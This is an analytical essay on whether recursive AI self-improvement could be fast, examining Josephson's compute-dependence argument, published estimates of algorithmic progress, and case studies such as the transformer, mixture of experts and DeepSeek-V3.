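# Algorithmic progress and AI takeoff speed: does finding compute-dependent advances set the pace of recursive self-improvement?

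## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Companies train them with more computing power, and researchers find ways to get more out of the computing power they already have. Making more chips requires factories and takes years, whereas a better method can go into the next training run. So if a company could run thousands of automated researchers on machines it already owns, and those researchers kept finding better methods, AI progress might speed up sharply even without new chips.

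Researchers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement would be fast. Henry Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tied the answer to methods that help only in very large training runs. If most past progress came from such methods, that speed would depend heavily on how easily automated researchers could find more of them. The argument is short, but it uses about a dozen terms, several of which the literature uses loosely.

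### Compute, loss and software progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The term normally covers only the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Experiment compute is what the company uses to test research ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final training runs and the rest to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

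A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to this trend so that they can predict the loss of a training run before doing it.

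Software progress means every improvement that does not come from more compute, including better algorithms, training recipes and data. Many authors call all of this "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that label a misnomer, since better data may account for much of the improvement. Algorithmic progress in the narrower sense excludes data.

Improvements differ in kind, which makes their sizes hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to set techniques as unlike as web browsing and step-by-step prompting side by side, and they chose training compute as the common currency. Their compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, takes four steps. Measure a model that had training compute C and lacks the new technique. Measure one that had the same compute and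 uses it. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the second, better score. The CEG is C′/C. In numbers:

- The new method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10²² FLOP.
- The old method needs 2 × 10²² FLOP to reach 2.5, so the CEG is 2: half the compute suffices.

A CEG is always relative to a particular measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not necessarily mean a technique is as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute usually improves performance on many tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

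A CEG can also be specific to a particular scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write it as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. f(C) is roughly constant for a compute-independent advance and grows with C for a compute-dependent one, which at small scale may do nothing or even make the model worse. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which two advances are both worth 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but at 10²⁵ FLOP one is still worth 2× and the other 1,000×. The terms "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" come from Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*; Gundlach and colleagues use "scale-dependent" and "scale-invariant" instead.

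### Self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, which then improve their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that certainty. They argue that progress could slow even if AI automated all AI research, because each idea might be harder to find than the last or some other input might run short. They also complain that authors use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has fully automated the process.

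Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months, while a new chip factory takes years. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress driven by the software loop alone, with the stock of compute roughly fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson asked whether one would follow once AI systems could do all AI research and development. They examined two obstacles: fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models takes time to train.

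Cunningham and colleagues use "explosion" only in a stricter mathematical sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Josephson's argument depends only on the looser sense of the word.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI can do most AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) expresses it as the number of years of progress, at the recent pace, that happen in one calendar year.

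### Josephson's argument

Josephson was a research manager at XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, when he wrote his essay for Epoch AI's newsletter in May 2025. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves to superintelligence within a few years, and he drew on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, which he co-authored. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

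1. The largest past gains came from compute-dependent advances.
2. Such advances are hard to find and costly to verify.
3. Automating AI research adds research labour but does not add compute.
4. Therefore the pace of takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can discover compute-dependent advances.

In support of the first premise, Josephson credits compute-dependent advances with "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative CEG to date. His leading example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, which he estimates gave a 10–50× gain at large scale. He compares this with three compute-independent advances that together gave about 3.5× in XLab's small experiments. He grants that compute-independent advances let progress continue on fixed hardware, but thinks their gains are small compared with those from compute-dependent advances.

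For the second premise, Josephson claims only that compute-dependent advances are "hard to find and non-trivial to verify", not that every idea needs a run the size of the largest models. Tom Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, a point that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes at length. Josephson replies that experiments now considered small use much more compute than they once did. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips) is small compared with the training of GPT-4, but far beyond what independent researchers can afford. He expects such mid-scale runs to show which ideas are promising.

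Josephson never states the third premise, but the idea of a *software* intelligence explosion implies it, since such an explosion by definition gets no new hardware. The sceptic's version, as Forethought states it, is that machine learning is empirical, experiments take compute, and past a certain point, having more AI systems write the code for those experiments makes little difference.

The conclusion is conditional, so it doesn't imply that takeoff will be slow. Takeoff would be fast if AI systems were good at finding compute-dependent advances. The argument also assumes, though no numbered step states it, that future gains will come from the same kind of advance as past ones. Without that assumption, the first premise applies only to past progress.

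### Three meanings of "compute-dependent"

The move from the first premise to the second is quicker than it looks, because "compute-dependent" can carry any of three claims:

- The gain grows with scale. The method saves a larger factor of compute in a large training run than in a small one.
- The idea can only be found at scale. Nothing that happens in a small model would lead anyone to think of it, or to keep it after trying it.
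- The idea can only be verified at scale. Small experiments may suggest it, but only a large run can show whether it works.

Sanderson and colleagues classify advances by how much the gain over the previous method grows between a baseline level of compute and a higher one. They add that the label refers to where the main benefits are "validated and fully realized", and that researchers may often find such ideas in smaller experiments. Their definition therefore leaves open whether finding an advance takes large amounts of compute, though the word "validated" includes part of the claim about verification. In an essay, Josephson goes further and claims that the largest advances needed "large amounts of compute to develop and validate", which covers both finding and verifying. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* addressed this step directly. The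 commenter argued that the important question is whether mostly small experiments can find improvements that work at large scale, and that it hardly matters whether the improvements work equally well at both scales.

An invented case shows how far apart the claims are. Suppose the CEG of some new method doubles every time training compute goes up tenfold:

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | CEG of the new method |
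|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 128, if the trend holds |

A student thinks of the method while working on the smallest of these models, where it performs worse than the old one. That result alone would lead her to discard it, but she compares the two methods at the four small sizes, sees the gain double each time, extends the line and predicts a gain of 128 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Her company then trains at that size and gets 128. The gain depends very strongly on compute, yet a tiny model was enough to find the idea, and all four comparisons together used less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute of one old-method run at 10²⁵ FLOP. The company had good reason to try the method at that size even before the large run confirmed her prediction.

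If the true curve instead goes flat above 10²⁰ FLOP, extending the student's line still gives 128, but the company gets 4. She could not have discovered this with any experiment within her budget. In this case, the idea takes little compute to find but a lot to verify. Epoch AI suggests that some real advances are like this, including training models to reason at length before they answer. That idea could have come from work on small models, but researchers could only learn whether it was worthwhile by scaling up.

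With a fixed supply of chips, the input that runs short depends on which claim is true. If the only true claim is that gains grow with scale, the search for ideas can continue with little compute, but training compute runs short. The student's method stays at 128 for as long as training runs stay at 10²⁵ FLOP. Some past software progress may have come from old advances becoming worth more with every larger run, and that part would stop. If ideas only turn up at scale, extra researchers are of limited use because they lack the compute to run informative experiments. If verification needs scale, ideas arrive but pile up untested. In both cases the scarce input is experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat training compute and experiment compute as separate bottlenecks.

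### What follows if a premise fails

The premise that compute-dependent advances produced the largest gains is a historical claim, and it could be wrong. The measure of progress may be misleading (*How software progress is measured*), or particular advances may be misclassified (*Sorting advances by whether they need scale*). It also matters what would make a gain grow with compute (*Why some gains grow with compute*) and how much of the total a few advances supplied (*Whether progress comes from a few large advances*). If progress has instead come mostly from many modest improvements that work at any scale, automated researchers could find more of them with experiments that need little compute, and takeoff could be fast on fixed hardware until such improvements became scarce. Better data might have a similar effect. Epoch AI raises the possibility that building better environments for reinforcement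 learning, the tasks on which models practise, could by itself cause a software intelligence explosion, though it adds that gains from data could also depend on scale.

The premise about difficulty contains two claims, and either could be false on its own (*How much compute it takes to find an advance* and *Whether small experiments predict gains at large scale*). If finding ideas takes little compute but checking them takes a lot, the test runs set the pace of takeoff, however many automated researchers there are. If checking takes little compute but good ideas are rare, takeoff depends on research talent, which automation would supply in bulk. If finding and checking both take little compute, experiment compute is no longer much of an obstacle, but fixed training runs still limit gains that grow with scale.

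The premise that automation adds no compute is true of chips by stipulation, but the same chips could still support more experiments. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. More and better researchers might also design experiments that need less compute. If either effect is strong enough, the loop could accelerate even though the advances it needs require a lot of compute. Researchers use growth models to try to estimate how strong the effects would have to be (*The self-improvement loop when compute is fixed*).

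The argument's unstated assumption that the future will resemble the past could be wrong in either direction. As Forethought notes, a history of compute-dependent advances suggests that progress on fixed compute would be slower than older estimates implied. But if each new scale reveals ideas that smaller runs did not, a company that froze its compute at a very high level might still have plenty left to find. How good AI systems are at finding such ideas is already partly documented (*What AI systems have contributed to AI research so far*). If they are very good at it, all three premises could be true and takeoff could still be fast.

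## How software progress is measured

Josephson's estimate that compute-dependent advances supplied about 99% of past gains depends on an estimate of the total gain, and published totals differ by orders of magnitude. Most of these totals come from records of older models' training compute, release dates and some measure of performance. If later models reach the same performance with less compute, researchers count the saving as software progress.

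Calculating a yearly rate from such records requires estimates of how much performance improves in a year at fixed compute and how much it improves with extra compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, and models released a year later score 5 points higher at the same compute. The year's improvement then equals the gain from about 3.2 times the compute, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If ten times the compute added only 5 points, the same improvement would equal the gain from ten times the compute. Underestimating the effect of compute therefore leads to overestimating software progress, and much of the disagreement about software progress comes from different estimates of that effect.

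Researchers can also rerun old methods instead of relying on records. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet, the best model of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that the measured gain depends on the performance target. If the target is easy, better methods look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. Better methods seem to explain almost all the progress towards a very hard target, since early models might never have reached it.

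### Estimates from loss

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for over 400 language models on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. For about 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and amount of training data, all of which the method needs.

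They began with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. To add software progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage every year, so that a 2020 model behaves like a larger 2015 model with more data. They then chose the growth rates that best fit the recorded losses. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

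Effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten best gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Anson Ho has since reported in an Epoch AI newsletter essay that updated data widened the main estimate's interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

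The best-known figure from the study is a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. The compute used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so more compute still contributed more than better software did. The 22,000× figure is an order-of-magnitude guess at best. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a saving of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. The total is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400×, while the two ends of the original confidence interval give about 190× and 17 million×.

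### Estimates from benchmarks

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first long phase in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect what models learn afterwards, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they leave no long record to fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The predicted score is 50% when the two numbers are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same one. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models.

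They then assumed a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

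The estimate therefore depends on a k derived from twelve models, all from one company. Using the k from Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and using the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the range across the three families is 1× to 50×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from every model with known compute, which lowered their estimate of software progress to between 2.7× and 3.5×. They expected this bias because later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted to compute alone attributes some of the software's effect to compute. A regression on both compute and date gave 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×.

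### Catching up is different from moving the frontier

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and set a series of thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median slope was a 16× reduction in training compute per year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, gave 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

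The slopes range from 2× a year at one threshold to about 30,000× at another. The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less compute, by Scher's data. Scher acknowledges that nobody discovered an order of magnitude of better algorithms in that week. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model drove the result, because their developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average dropped to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

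The method also relies on the model with the lowest compute, so underestimating one model's compute can distort the trend. Recent models do better partly by reasoning at length before they answer, which uses compute that the training figure leaves out. Scher's overall estimate of the rate is about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Even a perfect estimate of this would not measure frontier progress, the kind that matters for takeoff. Frontier progress is how much further better software takes the best models on a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure because it depends on runs that nobody did, such as a model trained in 2012 with today's compute and 2012's methods.

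Catch-up can be faster because other developers know that the capability is possible and can train on the leading model's output. This technique, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of a model called BERT while using only 3% of the compute that had gone into training BERT. But somebody had to train BERT first. Distilling a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP produces copies that need less compute, but it doesn't make the next run of 10²⁵ FLOP any better, which a software intelligence explosion would require.

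So a catch-up rate of 20× or 60× shouldn't be used directly in a forecast of takeoff. Frontier progress could also be faster than catch-up progress, as Scher points out. If extra compute improves frontier models very little, even a modest software improvement there would be equivalent to a huge amount of extra compute.

| Estimate | Kind of progress | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, from loss, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) |
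| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | Benchmarks, all models with known compute | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | 2–200× (80%, around his own guess of 20×) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including after pre-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

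Anson Ho made the last of these guesses, and he says he might give a different one on another day. Several well-known figures are close to 3× a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one of them concerns the cost of running models, while the others concern the cost of training them.

### Why the fits can mislead

Compute and software improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell which made the models better. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation. On its own, this overlap mostly makes the estimate of software progress noisy.

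Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. The 2024 equation treats software quality as a function of the date alone, as if every developer had equally good methods in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and they decide how much compute and data to use knowing how good their methods are. The bias can then go either way:

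- If developers with better methods also train on more data, the fit credits the data with what the methods did, and software progress comes out too low.
- If better methods let a developer win with less data, the fit makes data look less useful than it is, and software progress comes out too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and assuming true progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

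Whitfill also makes a rough guess at the actual size of the bias. The exponent on data, β in the scaling law, is estimated at about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but at about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two figures could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

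A ninefold correction to the whole rate would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the total gain over nine years would be less than 3×. Yet Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, a comparison that doesn't depend on Ho and colleagues' fit. Some selection bias seems likely, but it probably doesn't inflate the rate by a factor of nine.

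The other doubtful assumption, which bears directly on Josephson's argument, is in effect that all advances are compute-independent. In the *Rosetta Stone* equation, progress raises b but does not change k, so the line relating capability to compute shifts up without getting steeper.

In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues consider what happens if k changes instead. If a new method made the line 10% steeper, for example, and the old and new lines crossed at 10²¹ FLOP, the method's CEG would be 1 at the crossing, about 1.6 at 10²³ FLOP and about 2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company using the method that went from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP would record more software progress without having discovered anything new.

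They didn't have enough frontier models at widely different scales to test for this. The 2024 data don't settle it either, because versions of Ho and colleagues' equation in which the exponents change over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

The same problem affects their estimate for the transformer, a CEG of 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP and 6.6× at 10²² FLOP. Their equation lowers a transformer's loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the fit could hardly have produced anything but a similar CEG at both. The estimate is therefore little evidence against Josephson's claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Testing that claim requires training old and new methods at several scales, as Gundlach and colleagues later did (*Why some gains grow with compute*).

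### Better data or better algorithms

If software progress runs at 10× a year, six years of it multiply to a factor of a million. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Epoch AI doubts that the differences between their algorithms can account for a gain that large. Better training data is one possible explanation. In the 2024 equation, effective data grows if a model learns more from each token or if the tokens are better, and fitting the equation can't separate the two effects.

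Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that algorithmic progress has come mostly from better data. Developers used to train on mostly raw web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on data, which they filter, rewrite, partly generate with other models, and aim at the tasks they care about. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to matter more again by 2025, including new attention designs and reinforcement learning that finally worked, though he thinks reinforcement learning worked partly because of better data.

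In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They couldn't compare losses fairly across datasets, so they used scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

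At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the whole period, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, using both would cut compute by a factor of about 44. But Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute savings, however, seem to overlap a good deal, so there may be no single correct way to divide the total between data and algorithms.

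Their largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which could distort the comparison in two ways. Many changes to model design keep very large runs stable or make them affordable, and these changes help small runs little. Careful data filtering may matter most for small models, because large models can also learn from mediocre text, and a developer who filters too hard for a large model will run out of text and have to repeat it. Both effects would make algorithms more important at the frontier than in this experiment. The experiment's estimate of 1.57× a year is consistent with this, since it is far below the older estimate of 3×, and Patel and Han list gains that only appear at scale as one of several possible reasons for the gap.

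A fast yearly rate is therefore poor evidence that researchers are discovering many new algorithms. The same rate could come from better data, distillation, or old advances that help more as training runs grow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model software progress as depending on compute and not on research labour. They chose that assumption partly for simplicity, but it shows that a fast measured rate doesn't by itself mean that more researchers would make it faster.

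If data supplied most of the gain, Josephson could be right that the largest *algorithmic* advances were compute-dependent, but those advances would account for only part of past progress. Takeoff speed would then depend less on whether AI systems can find another advance like the transformer and more on whether they can keep improving training data, which might be easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, whose comment Patel and Han report, noted that automated researchers could test many past data improvements by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data helped even in very small runs, so at least some of these tests need little compute.

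But most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed stock of text can't keep producing gains forever. Further progress of this kind would need new sources or synthetic data, and they didn't test either. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

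## Sorting advances by whether they need scale

A trend fitted to hundreds of models can't show which methods produced it. Sanderson and colleagues instead studied seven well-known methods individually. They estimated a CEG for each method from published results and labelled the method compute-dependent or compute-independent. They then trained small models to check some of the labels. Josephson's premise that the largest gains came from compute-dependent advances rests mainly on this study.

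### The rule

Sanderson and colleagues classify an advance by how much its gain grows with compute. Josephson's essay describes the same study but defines the categories differently. It calls an advance compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" as scale increases, and compute-dependent if it gives little or no benefit until compute is high.

A method that gives a 2× gain in a small run and a 100× gain in a large one is compute-dependent under the paper's rule but compute-independent under the essay's. The transformer may well be such a method, and it has the largest estimated gain of the seven.

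Either rule requires the same comparison at widely different scales, which published work rarely includes, so the researchers also relied on indirect evidence. They compared successive generations within the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek model families, to minimize differences in training data, and picked methods that kept reappearing. They took a method's use in only the largest models as a sign that it was compute-dependent, and its use in both small and large models as a sign that it was compute-independent.

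However, whether developers adopt a method is only weak evidence of what it does. Developers may leave a method out of small models because it is awkward to implement, or because it saves a resource, such as memory, that is plentiful at that scale. Neither reason implies that the method gives a smaller gain in a small model.

### The seven advances

Most of the seven concern attention, the central operation in a transformer. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to calculate how much of each of those tokens' values to use. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

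| Advance | How it works | Estimated CEG | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Uses attention to let tokens draw on one another directly, where recurrent networks pass information along one token at a time | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Divides parts of the network into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with a chosen subset of earlier tokens instead of all of them | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
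| Multi-query attention | Makes all heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text | about 1 in training | Dependent |
| Rotary embeddings | Mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on the position | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside each layer, separately for each token, which speeds up training | 1.67 | Independent |
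| FlashAttention | Computes ordinary attention in blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory | 1, but 2–4× faster | Independent |

The study's main historical finding is that the compute-dependent advances mostly have the larger numbers. But the numbers come from very different kinds of comparison, and few of the comparisons changed only the method in question.

### Working the transformer estimate

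The transformer's range, which was 10–50× in the study's first version, can be calculated from the first results its inventors published, in 2017. They estimated training compute by multiplying training time, the number of chips and the speed of each chip. The scores below are for English-to-German translation on the BLEU scale, which compares a system's output with human translations.

| System | BLEU score | Training compute (FLOP) |
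|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base model | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |

GNMT was Google's recurrent translation system, and ConvS2S was a convolutional one. The ConvS2S ensemble used 23 times as much compute as the base transformer, and the GNMT ensemble used 55 times as much. Since the transformer also scored higher than either ensemble, the true CEG over both systems would be larger than these ratios.

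However, the CEG depends heavily on which model the transformer is compared with. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, which takes a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy. The GNMT ensemble used about eight times the compute of the single GNMT model and scored 1.7 points more. The base transformer used only 2.9 times less compute than the single ConvS2S model, but scored about two points higher. Its CEG against single models must therefore be more than 2.9, but finding out how much more would require scaling one of them up until it matched the transformer's score of 27.3.

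Josephson describes the transformer's gain as 10–50× "at large scale", but a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about three million times as much compute as the base transformer did. These results are good evidence that the transformer already gave a large gain in a tiny run, but they can't show whether the gain grows with compute, because that would take a second comparison at a much larger scale.

### The other compute-dependent advances

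For mixture of experts, the lower estimate of 7× comes from the Switch Transformer, a Google model that trained about seven times faster than an ordinary transformer using the same compute per token. The upper estimate of 11× comes from DeepSeek-V3.

The evidence that this gain depends on scale is mixed. DeepSeek's earlier mixture-of-experts model, with 16 billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a CEG of 2.5. The increase from 2.5 to 11 suggests that the gain grows with scale, though the two comparisons also involve different rival models and training data. However, Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers had seen similar benefits in older recurrent networks that used roughly a thousandth of the compute per token of the smallest Switch experiments. They grant that mixture of experts is not "extremely compute-dependent" but still classify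 it as dependent, partly because its largest measured gains came above 10²³ FLOP, and partly because the whole model must be held in memory even though each token uses only a small part of it.

The estimate for sparse attention draws on two results from OpenAI's *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), both measured on a large sample of Wikipedia text. First, each training step took 2.4 times as long with ordinary attention as with sparse attention (1.31 versus 0.55 units of time), and the sparse model ended with a slightly better loss. Second, a sparse model with 95 million parameters matched Transformer-XL, a rival design with 277 million, or 2.9 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6.9, and counting Transformer-XL as only twice the size gives 4.8, so the published range of 4.8–7 probably comes from this multiplication.

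But multiplying them makes sense only if Transformer-XL took as long per parameter as the model with ordinary attention. Transformer-XL is a different architecture, and nobody timed it in this comparison. The controlled result supports a gain of about 2.4×.

That gain also seems to depend more on the length of the text than on the size of the model. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In tests on small models in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, the best sparse pattern cut the time per step by a factor of 2.4 on sequences of 12,288 tokens and by a factor of 1.4 on images represented as 3,072 bytes. Long sequences require more compute, so sparse attention will often look compute-dependent in practice, but a researcher can test it by giving a small model a long text.

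Multi-query attention speeds up text generation but hardly changes training time. In the small translation model that Noam Shazeer used when he introduced the method in 2019, training took 13.0 microseconds per token with it and 13.2 without. Generating text took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46, a speedup of about 12×. Sanderson and colleagues label the method compute-dependent because memory was not a pressing concern in the small models of 2019 and became one as models grew. But their 12× figure comes from one of those small models, so the benefit was measurable from the start, though people may have cared more about it later.

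The speedup could matter for takeoff even though it adds nothing to the training CEG. Automated researchers would work by generating text and code, so a company that needs less hardware to generate tokens could run more of these researchers on the chips it has.

### The compute-independent advances

The 1.7× for rotary embeddings is the ratio between two model sizes. A BERT model with 110 million parameters and a model with rotary embeddings and, according to the study, 65 million parameters did about equally well after the same number of training steps. Any other difference between the two models would also affect the result.

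A cleaner test changes only the way the model marks positions. *AdaRoPE* (2026) did this for a newer variant in which the rotation can differ from one attention head to another. It tested the variant on four kinds of model, with between 430 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and found that it consistently beat strong alternatives. The paper didn't express the improvement as a CEG. Still, researchers were improving a compute-independent advance five years after its introduction, using models far smaller than frontier models.

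For layer normalisation, Sanderson and colleagues used a 2016 result in which a recurrent network converged about 60% faster with the method. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data between a chip's slow and fast memory, so the chip spends less time waiting. Its CEG is about 1 when compute is measured by counting arithmetic operations.

A CEG of 1 understates how much FlashAttention matters to the takeoff argument, because on a fixed stock of chips, a faster training run is as useful as one that needs fewer operations.

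### DeepSeek-V3

Josephson and his co-authors use DeepSeek-V3 as a case study of how far better methods can make up for scarce hardware. US export controls had limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to the best chips. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well, took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s. That is 11.1 times as many, and Sanderson and colleagues use this ratio as the upper estimate for mixture of experts.

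The true saving is larger than this, because DeepSeek had weaker chips and its model did slightly better on benchmarks. But mixture of experts can't account for all of it, because DeepSeek also changed other things. It used a form of attention that compresses the stored keys and values, and it did some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which lets a chip do more operations per hour. The two companies also trained on different data, and some people have suggested that DeepSeek's included text generated by other companies' models.

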